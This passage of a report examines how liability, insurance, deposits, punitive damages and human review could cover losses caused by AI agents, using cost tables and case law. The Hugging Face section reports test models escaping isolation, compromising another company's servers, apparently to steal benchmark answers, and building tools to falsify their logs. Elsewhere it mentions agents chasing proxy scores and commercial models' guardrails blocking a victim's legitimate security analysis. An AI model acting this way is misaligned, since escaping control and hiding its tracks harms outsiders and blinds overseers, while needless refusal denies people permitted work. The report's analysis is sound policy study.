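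A fault that harms every customer is an extreme case, because customers use different versions, tools and permissions. A model that becomes more likely to delete data can do so only where it has the credentials. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, which included shared failures with probabilities of up to 5%, a premium formula without a tail charge threatened solvency more than the shared failures did. Customers can also share a hosting company, and one that accepts immediate deletions exposes them all to the same mistake.

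Insurers can respond by setting a sublimit for shared failures, buying reinsurance or reassessing customers after a major model upgrade. Governments can also agree to cover the largest losses. A deployer should check whether its policy treats a fault in a widely used model differently from an isolated mistake, because a limit on shared losses would apply when many customers were claiming at once. The deployer can also reduce its exposure by testing each new model version before giving it access to live systems.

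### Do premiums only transfer losses?

Xu and colleagues found that accurate premiums leave CVaR95 unchanged, but this result depends on how their simulated buyers can respond to the price. A buyer can refuse a policy that costs too much, but can't add a check or restrict the agent. Real deployers can do both, so insurance may affect how many losses occur.

Insurance may increase losses through moral hazard. Xu and colleagues warn that a fully insured provider has less reason to invest in safety, and that an insured user may give the agent higher-stakes work. They suggest remedies such as making customers bear part of each loss and disclose how they use the agent.

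Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance each year of an agent destroying a $100,000 database. A confirmation step that costs $1,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $1,500 a year, so the step is worth having. Whether the deployer still wants the step after buying insurance depends on the policy. The last row assumes the insurer charges 1.3 times the expected loss.

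| Insurance | What the step saves the deployer each year | Does the deployer add it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium with or without the step | $0 | No |
| Cover for 80% of the loss, same premium with or without the step | $300 | No |
| Full cover, lower premium with the step | $1,950 | Yes |

In this example, 20% coinsurance is too low to preserve the deployer's incentive to add the step, which pays for itself only if the deployer bears at least two-thirds of each loss. Lowering the premium when the deployer adds the step works better. It makes the incentive slightly stronger than it was without insurance, because the deployer also saves the insurer's 30% markup.

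In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished measures that reduce the size of a loss from measures that reduce its probability. Insurance tends to replace the first kind. A backup and an insurance policy both leave the deployer better off after a deletion, so having one reduces the need for the other. A deployer that would go bankrupt without its database might pay far more for a backup than it expects the backup to save, but it no longer has to if insurance is available at a reasonable price.

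Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage measures that make a loss less likely if the premium falls when the customer takes more care. If the premium doesn't depend on care, insurance weakens the incentive to take it, as in the second row of the table. For agents, this suggests that insurance is more likely to replace spare backups, which reduce the size of a loss, than approval steps, which make a loss less likely, provided the insurer charges less when approval steps are used.

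The insurer can reward only precautions it can verify. Traces could be more useful for this than for setting a price, because they can show whether somebody approved a migration or the agent did a dry run first. If an $80 review removed all the risk that the DataSync migration adds, it would reduce the first term of the premium alone by about $5,000. A discount of even a tenth of that would be a strong reason to do the review.

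Xu and colleagues also propose changing the price during a run, in proportion to the estimated probability of failure. In DataSync, that probability rises from 4.7% to 22.6% at the migration, so the price would rise almost fivefold. A customer who learned this before the migration ran could stop and make a backup. But the customer could also avoid the charge by ending the session and restarting immediately, so the researchers suggest a clause that bases billing on the risk at the time of the alert.

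No one knows yet whether insurance would make real deployers of agents more careful or less, because no one has compared insured deployers with uninsured ones.

### Paying from a deposit

Payment from an insurance policy depends on the insurer agreeing that the loss is covered, and payment from a legal claim depends on the other party having the money. A deposit reduces the risk that the other party can't pay, because the money is set aside before the agent starts.

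In April 2026 Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. It combines a deposit with insurance. One of their examples is an agent that exchanges 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars, for a fee of $2:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task and what counts as success. The user puts the $2 fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until the task is finished.
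2. An underwriter assesses the risk. It asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for a deposit of $1 as collateral.
3. If both pay, the system releases the $10 to the agent.
4. The provider submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator decides whether the task succeeded.
5. After a success, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. After a failure, the user gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss, up to the policy's limit.

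If all $10 disappeared and the policy covered the full loss, $1 would come from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. Without the premium or the collateral, the task can go ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk. Escrow by itself protects only the fee, which is enough when an agent designs a slide presentation but not when it handles the user's money.

The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure probability of 15%. When the underwriter set premiums to cover only its expected losses, 44.6% of users bought cover and users' average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended in deficit. When it doubled the premium, only 12.6% bought cover and the average loss fell by 24%. Xu and colleagues found the same conflict between protecting more users and keeping the underwriter out of deficit.

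The scheme also reduced failures by 12% to 23%, because some jobs were cancelled when providers refused to post collateral. This is a crude form of prevention. The simulation assumes that providers are less willing to take part when collateral is high, and that half of users cancel when their provider refuses. An underwriter that wrongly treats every job as risky reduces failures by 40% to 42%, mostly by stopping nearly half of all jobs, including good ones.

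### Paying when an agent breaks a promise

Verifiable agent insurance, which Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed in October 2026, works more like a guarantee than an ordinary insurance policy. The agent's provider makes specific promises, for example, that an e-mail assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The provider also deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules. To change a promise, the provider must register a new one.

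While the agent works, software records its tool calls and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record. A user who believes the agent has broken a promise files a claim and puts down a small bond. The provider then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the fixed payout and the bond back. Otherwise the bond goes to the provider. Because the company facing a claim often holds the evidence, a provider that withholds or alters the record loses the claim.

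Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks. The rules flagged 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained a violation and 6.7% of the 298 runs that did not. When the researchers changed the software to keep better records, such as a structured entry for each permission the user gave, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false positive rate to 7.4%.

The combined rate hides large differences:

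| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Flagged with original records | Flagged with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attackers plant instructions | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench: customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench: office work | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

60% of the violations come from AgentDojo, where attacks often send money or information to an address that is easy to compare with an approved list. In customer service, the rules have to check whether a customer qualified for a refund or agreed to a change, and the evidence may appear only in the conversation. A shop should therefore expect a figure closer to the 18% than the 63.6% unless it improves its records. These figures also depend on labels from three language models, whose majority label agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

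False positives could be expensive because most sessions contain no violation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain one. At the original rates, the rules would flag about 64 of those 100 sessions and about 660 of the other 9,900. If users challenged every session, the provider would pay roughly ten mistaken claims for each justified one. A user would profit from doing this if the bond were less than about 8% of the payout, ignoring transaction fees.

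The system also can't determine what a general-purpose command does. A promise can require approval for each shell command, but the record may not show which files or databases a command deleted. At PocketOS, the rules could have flagged an unapproved command but probably not the loss of the database. The rules would work better when an agent uses a dedicated database tool that the provider has listed as destructive.

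Only someone registered for the session can file a claim. If a user's assistant sends a private file to the wrong person, the user could receive a payout, but the person described in the file could not. The deployer would need another way to compensate people outside the session.

### When the payout doesn't match the loss

Verifiable agent insurance pays a fixed amount however much harm the agent did, and pays at most once for each promise in a session. If that amount is $500, a user receives it whether the agent sends a stranger a lunch invitation or a customer database. The fixed amount makes claims faster, since nobody has to prove the size of the loss. But $500 would cover less than 2% of a $29,200 loss, and could leave someone with a trivial loss better off than before.

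A payout equal to the average harm may still be too low to encourage enough care, because the provider pays only for violations that are detected. If a violation causes $2,000 of harm on average and the rules detect 63.6% of violations, the provider would have to pay about $3,140 for each detected one to face the full cost. But a higher payout gives users more reason to provoke violations deliberately. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept claims for provoked violations as valid because an agent is supposed to keep its promises even when somebody tries to trick it.

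The deposit can also run out. In one example, the provider sets aside enough for ten payouts across all sessions, and later claimants have to wait for more money. A provider could drain the deposit by breaking its promise in sessions it controls and collecting the payouts itself. Users can see the balance before they start, but they cannot know whether it will last until they file a claim. If a model update made the agent break the same promise to hundreds of users, the claims would exhaust the deposit, just as they would strain an insurer.

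*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes matching the payout more closely to the loss. For each action it covers, a contract specifies how to repair the effect, what evidence to collect and how to calculate the payment. The system then pays for the loss that remains after the repair, up to a maximum backed by collateral. This is fairer than paying a fixed amount, but it takes more preparation for each tool. It works better for a wrongly booked flight, where the remaining loss may be a known cancellation fee, than for a leaked file, where nobody can calculate the loss from a contract beforehand.

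## Losses that money cannot repair

Liability, insurance and deposits all compensate victims with money, which cannot make up for some losses. The victim may have lost something that no amount of money can replace. It may be impossible to prove whose agent caused the loss, or the loss may fall on many people who never agreed to the risk. The damages may also exceed everything the responsible party owns.

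### Harm with no adequate price

Death is the clearest case. A court can order a payment to replace the income a family loses, but no sum compensates the person who died. Economists estimate the money value of a life from the small risks people accept. If workers take an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death, though none of them would accept $10 million to be killed. The figure is still useful in the break-even calculation for an agent that orders hospital medication, because it shows how much to spend on a check. Promising to pay that sum after a death cannot replace the check, because the patient never receives the money.

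Exposed secrets raise a similar problem for living victims, who can change a leaked password but cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again. The harm also varies greatly between people. One patient may have already told everyone about the diagnosis, while another may lose a job because of the leak. Compensation based on the average harm would overpay the first patient and underpay the second, who would not have accepted the leak for that amount.

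### Rights that others may override by paying

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed examined when someone should need permission to take or destroy what another person has a right to. Under a property rule, others can obtain a right only by agreeing a price with its holder. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without asking if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. A house can have both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, but the government can take the house for a road at an assessed value. Some rights are inalienable, meaning the holder cannot sell them.

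Suppose an AI company could gain $50,000 from a small firm's private records. A court would value the records at $20,000, but the firm would not sell them for less than $100,000. Under a liability rule, the company takes the records, pays $20,000 and gains $30,000, while the firm is $80,000 worse off. Under a property rule, the company must ask first and the firm refuses, avoiding a combined loss of $50,000.

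Liability rules exist because getting consent in advance is often impractical. A driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian she might hit, so the law lets her drive and makes her pay for the injuries she carelessly causes. A thief, however, could have offered to buy what he took. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if thieves only had to pay the value of what they took, every property rule would become a liability rule, so the penalty has to exceed that value.

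Something close to a property rule protects a company's systems and data from human hackers. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, for example, prohibits people from intentionally accessing a computer and taking information without authorisation, even if they offer to pay afterwards. Protection from somebody else's AI agent is less certain. If the agent's owner never meant it to enter the system, a court may treat the intrusion as an accident, leaving the victim with little more than a claim for damages. AB 316, the California law described earlier, rules out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but it doesn't establish that the owner intended the access.

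There is a good case for applying the property rule to agents too. Unlike the driver, a deployer can usually find out who owns a system and ask for permission, and it can block the agent's access to any system whose owner hasn't agreed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face believed the models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

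The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to contain material related to the benchmark.

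Money could compensate Hugging Face for the staff time it spent investigating about 17,600 agent actions and replacing its credentials. The exposure of the datasets would be much harder to price, and no payment can make them private again.

Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time. Delangue didn't ask for either kind of payment. The computing power might protect future victims, but it would not compensate the customers whose datasets the agents reached.

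Insurers also had trouble applying their policies to the event. Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, writes that standard cyber policies don't make clear who is liable when an AI system attacks without human instruction. Coverage is probably easier to determine for Hugging Face, whose systems were broken into by an outsider, than for OpenAI, whose own software was the intruder. An insurer could call the event an accident, because no employee ordered it, or a deliberate attack, because the agents worked for days to get in.

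Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that injurers can't buy insurance for their own intentional attacks. A victim who proves that a developer knew what its agents were doing may therefore win a stronger legal claim but lose the insurance money that would have paid it.

### When nobody can prove the cause

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify its owner. The next day OpenAI, "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", asked whether the breach had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face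 replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

Proving what caused the harm therefore depended heavily on an investigation by the company that had caused it. If OpenAI had not investigated, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had nobody to claim against. Rosanes reports that the agents had spent days developing tools to falsify their activity logs. A less thorough investigation might have found nothing.

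Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the victim can prove only that the agent belonged to one of three developers, each equally likely, this standard isn't met for any of them. Each has only a one-third chance of being the agent's developer, so none of them pays, even though one is certainly responsible.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women could not identify which company had made the drug that injured them. It allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. That was reasonable for manufacturers of the same drug, but it would work less well for AI agents, because a developer with a small market share might have by far the most dangerous agent.

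### People who never agreed to the risk

A developer and its customers share the benefits of an agent, but outsiders bear some of the risk. No developer could get consent from everyone whose computer its agents might reach after a failure, and this impracticality is the usual argument for a liability rule. But a liability rule works only if someone brings a claim. According to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), Delangue said that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers.

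A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST had not been hacked, as far as it knew, and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to the incident. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, LASST is asking for property-rule protection. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

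Such an order might change less than it seems, because unauthorised access is already illegal. It would mainly make the consequences of another intrusion faster and more severe. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its wording, which covers only "knowingly" accessing computers or causing others to access them. OpenAI could argue that this excludes an escape it did not foresee. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. A court would have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts.

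California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can act for the public without showing that he was a victim. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that its testing practices are a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large) and that it misled people about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

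Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. A court might count violations differently, but at one violation for each of 80 cases, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Surrendering profits is closer to what Calabresi and Melamed had in mind, because it removes the gain from taking without asking. But an internal test earns no revenue, so someone would have to work out how much of OpenAI's later profit came from it.

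### More harm than the injurer can pay for

Even a proven claim is worth no more than the injurer can pay, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Since the firm can lose only what it has, its expected payment is 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year, or one-hundredth of the expected harm.

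Suppose a $500,000 precaution would halve the chance of the disaster. It would avert $5 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50,000 in expected payments, so a firm that considers only its own costs won't buy it. The firm has even less incentive to reduce the size of the disaster. A precaution that cut the harm from $1 billion to $100 million would avert $9 million of expected harm a year but save the firm nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

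Limited assets can also have the opposite effect. In a bankruptcy, the firm would lose the money it spends on precautions anyway, so precautions are in effect slightly cheaper for it. Trout describes this effect but notes that it matters little when bankruptcy is unlikely. In the example, a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy lowers the effective cost of the $500,000 precaution by only about $2,500.

Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the possible harm is large enough. A developer worth $100 billion could no more pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe than the small firm could pay for its $1 billion one.

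### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay. If the law requires it to buy insurance, it pays a regular premium instead of facing a remote risk of bankruptcy, and precautions can lower that premium. The table shows what the $500,000 precaution would save the firm each year if the insurer charged exactly the expected claim and could verify the precaution.

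| Required cover | Annual premium without the precaution | What the precaution saves the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $550,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

Cover of $100 million is barely enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Full cover gives the right incentive, but its premium equals everything the firm owns, so the firm would probably have to close unless it could reduce the risk. Closing is the right result if the firm's work is worth less than the harm it is expected to cause, but the wrong one if the insurer has overestimated the risk.

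Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall, after allowing for moral hazard, only where something has distorted existing incentives, as judgment-proofness does, and where insurers reward precautions. They can do this through the lower premiums described earlier or by refusing cover to those who don't take precautions. He expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm outsiders, who can't push a company to take care by abandoning its product, as customers can. One of his examples, published seven months before the Hugging Face intrusion, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

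Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But insurers have also charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An ordinary mandate that many insurers compete to satisfy as cheaply as possible could easily lead to the same failures.

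Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance mandate covering only catastrophic risks from a few major AI developers. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The mandate would rule out pure captives, which are owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. A mutual could probably handle a $1 billion loss, but it would itself be judgment-proof for losses near its members' combined wealth. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and stands to benefit from more demand for such cover, though he says it did not fund the research.

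The plan also leaves out small deployers whose agents can erase a much larger customer's records. A law could require such firms to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insurance. Trout reports that, in theory, asset requirements work better when a firm mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance works better when it mainly controls the accident's size.

### Punitive damages for near misses

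After an AI catastrophe, there may be no one left who can pay compensation, or no court to order it. But conduct that risks a catastrophe may first cause a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, so that the developer also pays for the larger risk it took.

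Suppose a developer's testing has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. The testing also has a 10% chance of causing a similar accident that costs $1 million. To make the developer pay for the catastrophe's full expected harm, a court would have to add $1 billion in damages whenever the smaller accident happened ($100 million ÷ 0.10).

That is 1,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times the compensation, which here would be less than 1% of the amount needed. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law. The court would also need to estimate the 0.1% with no claims record to base it on.

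Punitive damages also depend on the victim suing. The Hugging Face intrusion is a plausible near miss, but the victim chose not to sue, so no court could have awarded them. The threat of a billion-dollar award would also give developers a strong reason to conceal small accidents. OpenAI discovered and disclosed its own part in the intrusion, and a company facing such an award might not look as hard. The remedy fails completely against the firm with $10 million, which couldn't pay the punitive damages either.

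### A public backstop

Governments can pay for losses that exhaust private insurance. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators bought private insurance, and the government promised to pay claims above it up to a fixed limit. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that all operators must pay into after a serious accident. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* draws lessons for AI from this history, and his *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes the state as insurer of last resort (both 2024). Developers would have to take part and pay fees based on their risk, which the state would estimate by surveying experts.

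The government's fees strongly affect the firm's incentive to reduce risk. In the $1 billion example, suppose private insurers cover the first $200 million and the government covers the other $800 million for free. Taxpayers are giving the firm cover worth $8 million a year. Halving the risk saves the firm only $1 million in premiums, whereas it would save $5 million if the government also charged a fee that fell in proportion to the risk. Free public cover weakens incentives in much the same way as an expected bailout, an effect economists call charity hazard.

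A strong argument for a backstop is that it can pay victims when nobody else could. But it can't undo a death or the exposure of a secret, and it may leave victims unpaid if they can't prove whose agent harmed them. The risk-based fees also depend on experts' estimates of events that have never happened. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for low ones.

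### Rules can be wrong too

These failures support prevention by rule, such as a ban on testing agents without proper isolation. But the regulator also needs to know how large the risk is and where it lies, which is one of the factors in Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation. Suppose 1,000 firms run agents, and only ten each have a 1% chance per year of causing $100 million in harm. A precaution that costs $50,000 per firm would halve the risk. Requiring it of all 1,000 firms costs $50 million to avert $5 million of expected harm, while requiring it of only the ten risky firms costs $500,000. A regulator that can't identify those ten may do more harm than good.

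The Hugging Face intrusion would have been hard to legislate for at first. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment, while Delangue saw a new kind of attack. If the researchers were right, routine inspection of test environments might be enough, but if Delangue was right, the industry would need much broader defences. OpenAI already had controls meant to keep the models off the internet. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. A rule requiring isolation would therefore have achieved little unless somebody also monitored whether it was working.

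Over-blocking can hurt the people a rule is meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety guardrails blocked the work because it involved malicious code, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers without those restrictions. It was entitled to investigate its own systems, but the commercial models could not tell a victim from an attacker. Providers could reduce such mistakes by verifying security teams in advance and letting them analyse attacks on systems they own.

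## Deciding whether to automate a task

Even an agent with good checks may cost more than the person it replaces. To find out, a deployer can add up the per-task costs of running, checking and insuring the agent and bearing the remaining losses, then compare the total with the cost of a person doing the same work, including that person's mistakes.

### The agent against a person

Suppose a company pays suppliers' invoices. An employee spends $12 worth of time on each invoice and makes mistakes that cost an average of $1.50. An agent costs $1 per invoice but has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $3,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $6. Having a reviewer check a payment before it goes out costs $8 and catches 60% of the dangerous ones. The company can also identify the riskiest tenth of payments, such as those to new bank accounts, and these make up 80% of the expected loss.

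| Arrangement | Labour or running cost | Review | Expected loss or premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $12.00 | – | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| Agent, no review | $1.00 | – | $6.00 | $7.00 |
| Agent, every payment reviewed | $1.00 | $8.00 | $2.40 | $11.40 |
| Agent, riskiest tenth reviewed | $1.00 | $0.80 | $3.12 | $4.92 |
| The same, insured at 1.4 times the expected loss | $1.00 | $0.80 | $4.37 | $6.17 |

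Reviewing the riskiest tenth of invoices costs an average of 80 cents per invoice and avoids $2.88 of expected loss. Reviewing every invoice costs $8 and avoids only $3.60, so it is worse than no review. A company that compared only full review with the employee would automate the work and save $2.10 per invoice, when it could have saved $8.58 by reviewing only the riskiest tenth.

In this example, reviewing every invoice is never the cheapest choice, however large the expected loss. Full review pays for itself only when the expected loss exceeds $13.33 per invoice, and by that point the employee is already cheaper than the agent with or without full review. A cheaper or more careful reviewer could change that.

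The next table varies one assumption at a time. The employee still costs $13.50 throughout.

| Change | No review | Every payment reviewed | One tenth reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 | $11.40 | $4.92 |
| A review costs $12 | $7.00 | $15.40 | $5.32 |
| The reviewer catches 13.6% | $7.00 | $14.18 | $7.15 |
| The company picks the tenth at random | $7.00 | $11.40 | $7.44 |
| Each loss is $10,000 | $21.00 | $17.00 | $12.20 |

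If a review costs $12, meaning that checking a payment takes as long as making it, reviewing every payment costs more than the employee. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth is still clearly worthwhile at that price, provided the reviewer is competent and the risk ranking is useful. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, or if the payments are chosen at random, selective review is slightly worse than no review. It breaks even if the reviewer catches about 17% of the dangerous payments, or if the chosen tenth carries about 22% of the expected loss.

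Insurance adds $1.25 per invoice, or about $12,500 a year for 10,000 invoices. With selective review, the company would expect about ten losses of $3,000 a year, which it can probably absorb. It therefore has little reason to pay an insurer 40% more than the losses cost. The $12,500 would probably be worth paying if the agent had a 1 in 500,000 chance of losing $3 million, which has the same expected loss but could bankrupt the company.

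The per-task figures leave out the cost of setting up the agent, including its sandbox, permissions and backups. If setup costs $20,000, the saving of $8.58 per invoice recovers it after about 2,300 invoices. Automating a rare task can therefore lose money even if the agent never makes a mistake.

They also assume that mistakes stay separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the cost per action when unreviewed mistakes make later ones worse:

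T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here, a is the share of actions that run without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If h is less than c, total cost is lowest when a is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost should run 78% of its actions without review. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, that share drops to 8%. If h exceeds c, every action should be reviewed.

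The first of those examples implies a β of about 1.28. If errors spread that strongly among the invoices, the expected loss without review would rise from $6 to $13.68, and the unchecked agent would cost $14.68, more than the employee. Under the formula, the company would review 87% of payments. That is probably too many, because the formula treats every action as equally risky and assumes that a review removes all harm. It also leaves out the option of giving the work back to a person. Still, the result is a good reason to look for errors that spread, such as a wrong bank account that the agent saves and reuses.

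### When customers bear the loss

Suppose the company's contracts make its customers bear the losses from mistaken payments. The unchecked agent then costs the company $1 per invoice, selective review costs it $1.80, and an employee costs it $12, so the company has no financial reason to review anything. Counting the customers' losses, the unchecked agent costs $7 per invoice and selective review costs $4.92.

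The distortion grows with the size of the loss. If each failure cost customers $30,000, the unchecked agent's full cost would be $61 per invoice, more than four times the employee's, but the company would still pay only $1 and choose to automate. To judge whether automation is worthwhile, and not just profitable, a deployer has to include the losses that its contracts pass to other people.

Spending more on checks is not always the right correction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on verification. Verification discourages agents from pursuing a proxy score instead of useful work, and it lowers a risk that all the firms share. Owners in the model still don't necessarily spend too little on verification, because when every firm verifies more, production and wages rise, and each owner earns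 less than expected.

In the same model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does make society better off. Firms have less capacity but waste less of it, so useful output hardly changes, while the shared risk falls. This result is theoretical, with no supporting data, but it suggests that running fewer agents and checking them better may help more than adding checks to a growing number of agents.

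### Testing whether a deployment is viable

Xu and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a formal test. For each action a deployer could take, such as letting the agent proceed or reviewing it first, they calculate

expected claim + λ × CVaR95 + cost of the control + administration − value to the buyer

The deployment is viable if this total is zero or less for the best available action. λ is the price of tail capital, the money held against the worst cases. The researchers applied the test to synthetic runs and recorded runs of real coding agents.

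| Runs | λ | Viable without control | Viable with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Synthetic | 0.3 | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Synthetic | 1.0 | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Real coding | 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Real coding | 0.3 | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Real coding | 1.0 | 83.6% | 83.9% |

Control makes many more of the synthetic deployments viable when tail capital is expensive, because each dollar it takes off the worst losses also saves a dollar of capital cost, but it makes some deployments unviable when tail capital is free.

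That second result conflicts with the definition of the test. The deployer can choose to let the agent proceed, so choosing the best action can never be worse than always letting it proceed, and the share of viable deployments should have stayed at 100%. A caption in the paper's appendix refers to control derived from the AI review panel, so the right-hand column probably shows the results of following the panel's recommendations, including reviews that cost more than they save.

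If so, the table understates the value of control. A deployer that could ignore the panel would keep every synthetic deployment viable at λ = 0 and at least 67.5% at λ = 1. The near-tie at λ = 0.3 may also hide deployments that the panel's reviews made unviable but that a better choice of reviews would have kept viable.

The gain of 16 percentage points at λ = 1 is also specific to the synthetic runs, a quarter of which are financial tasks with very large losses. On the real coding runs, control raised the share by only 0.3 points. In both sets, the number of deployments that pass depends largely on what the researchers assumed each task is worth to the buyer.

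The test also compares automation with leaving the task undone, so it doesn't settle whether a person should do the task instead. If paying an invoice is worth $30 to the company, the agent passes even with every payment reviewed at $12, although an employee would cost less. If paying it is worth only $10, an employee would cost more than that, while an agent with selective review would cost less. Automation can therefore create work that nobody did before, which brings new losses and new demand for reviewers.

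A provider might attract more buyers by promising to cover the losses its agent causes them. Xu and colleagues estimate how much adoption would have to rise for this promise to be worthwhile. If customers bore 20% of each loss, the required rise would be 10.4 percentage points for a coding start-up and 34.3 for a financial provider. A deductible and a sublimit would reduce the financial provider's figure to 19.8. They consider a rise of more than 35 points unlikely without a legal mandate, a shared pool or a public backstop, but nobody has measured how buyers would respond. For now, a deployer in finance should expect to arrange its own cover.

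### Reviewers as the bottleneck

The invoice example assumes that the company can buy as many reviews as it wants for $8 each. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, $8 pays for eight minutes, and reviewing 10,000 invoices takes about 1,330 hours, most of one person's working year. If cheap automation triples the number of invoices, reviewing them all takes 4,000 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest tenth of those takes 400.

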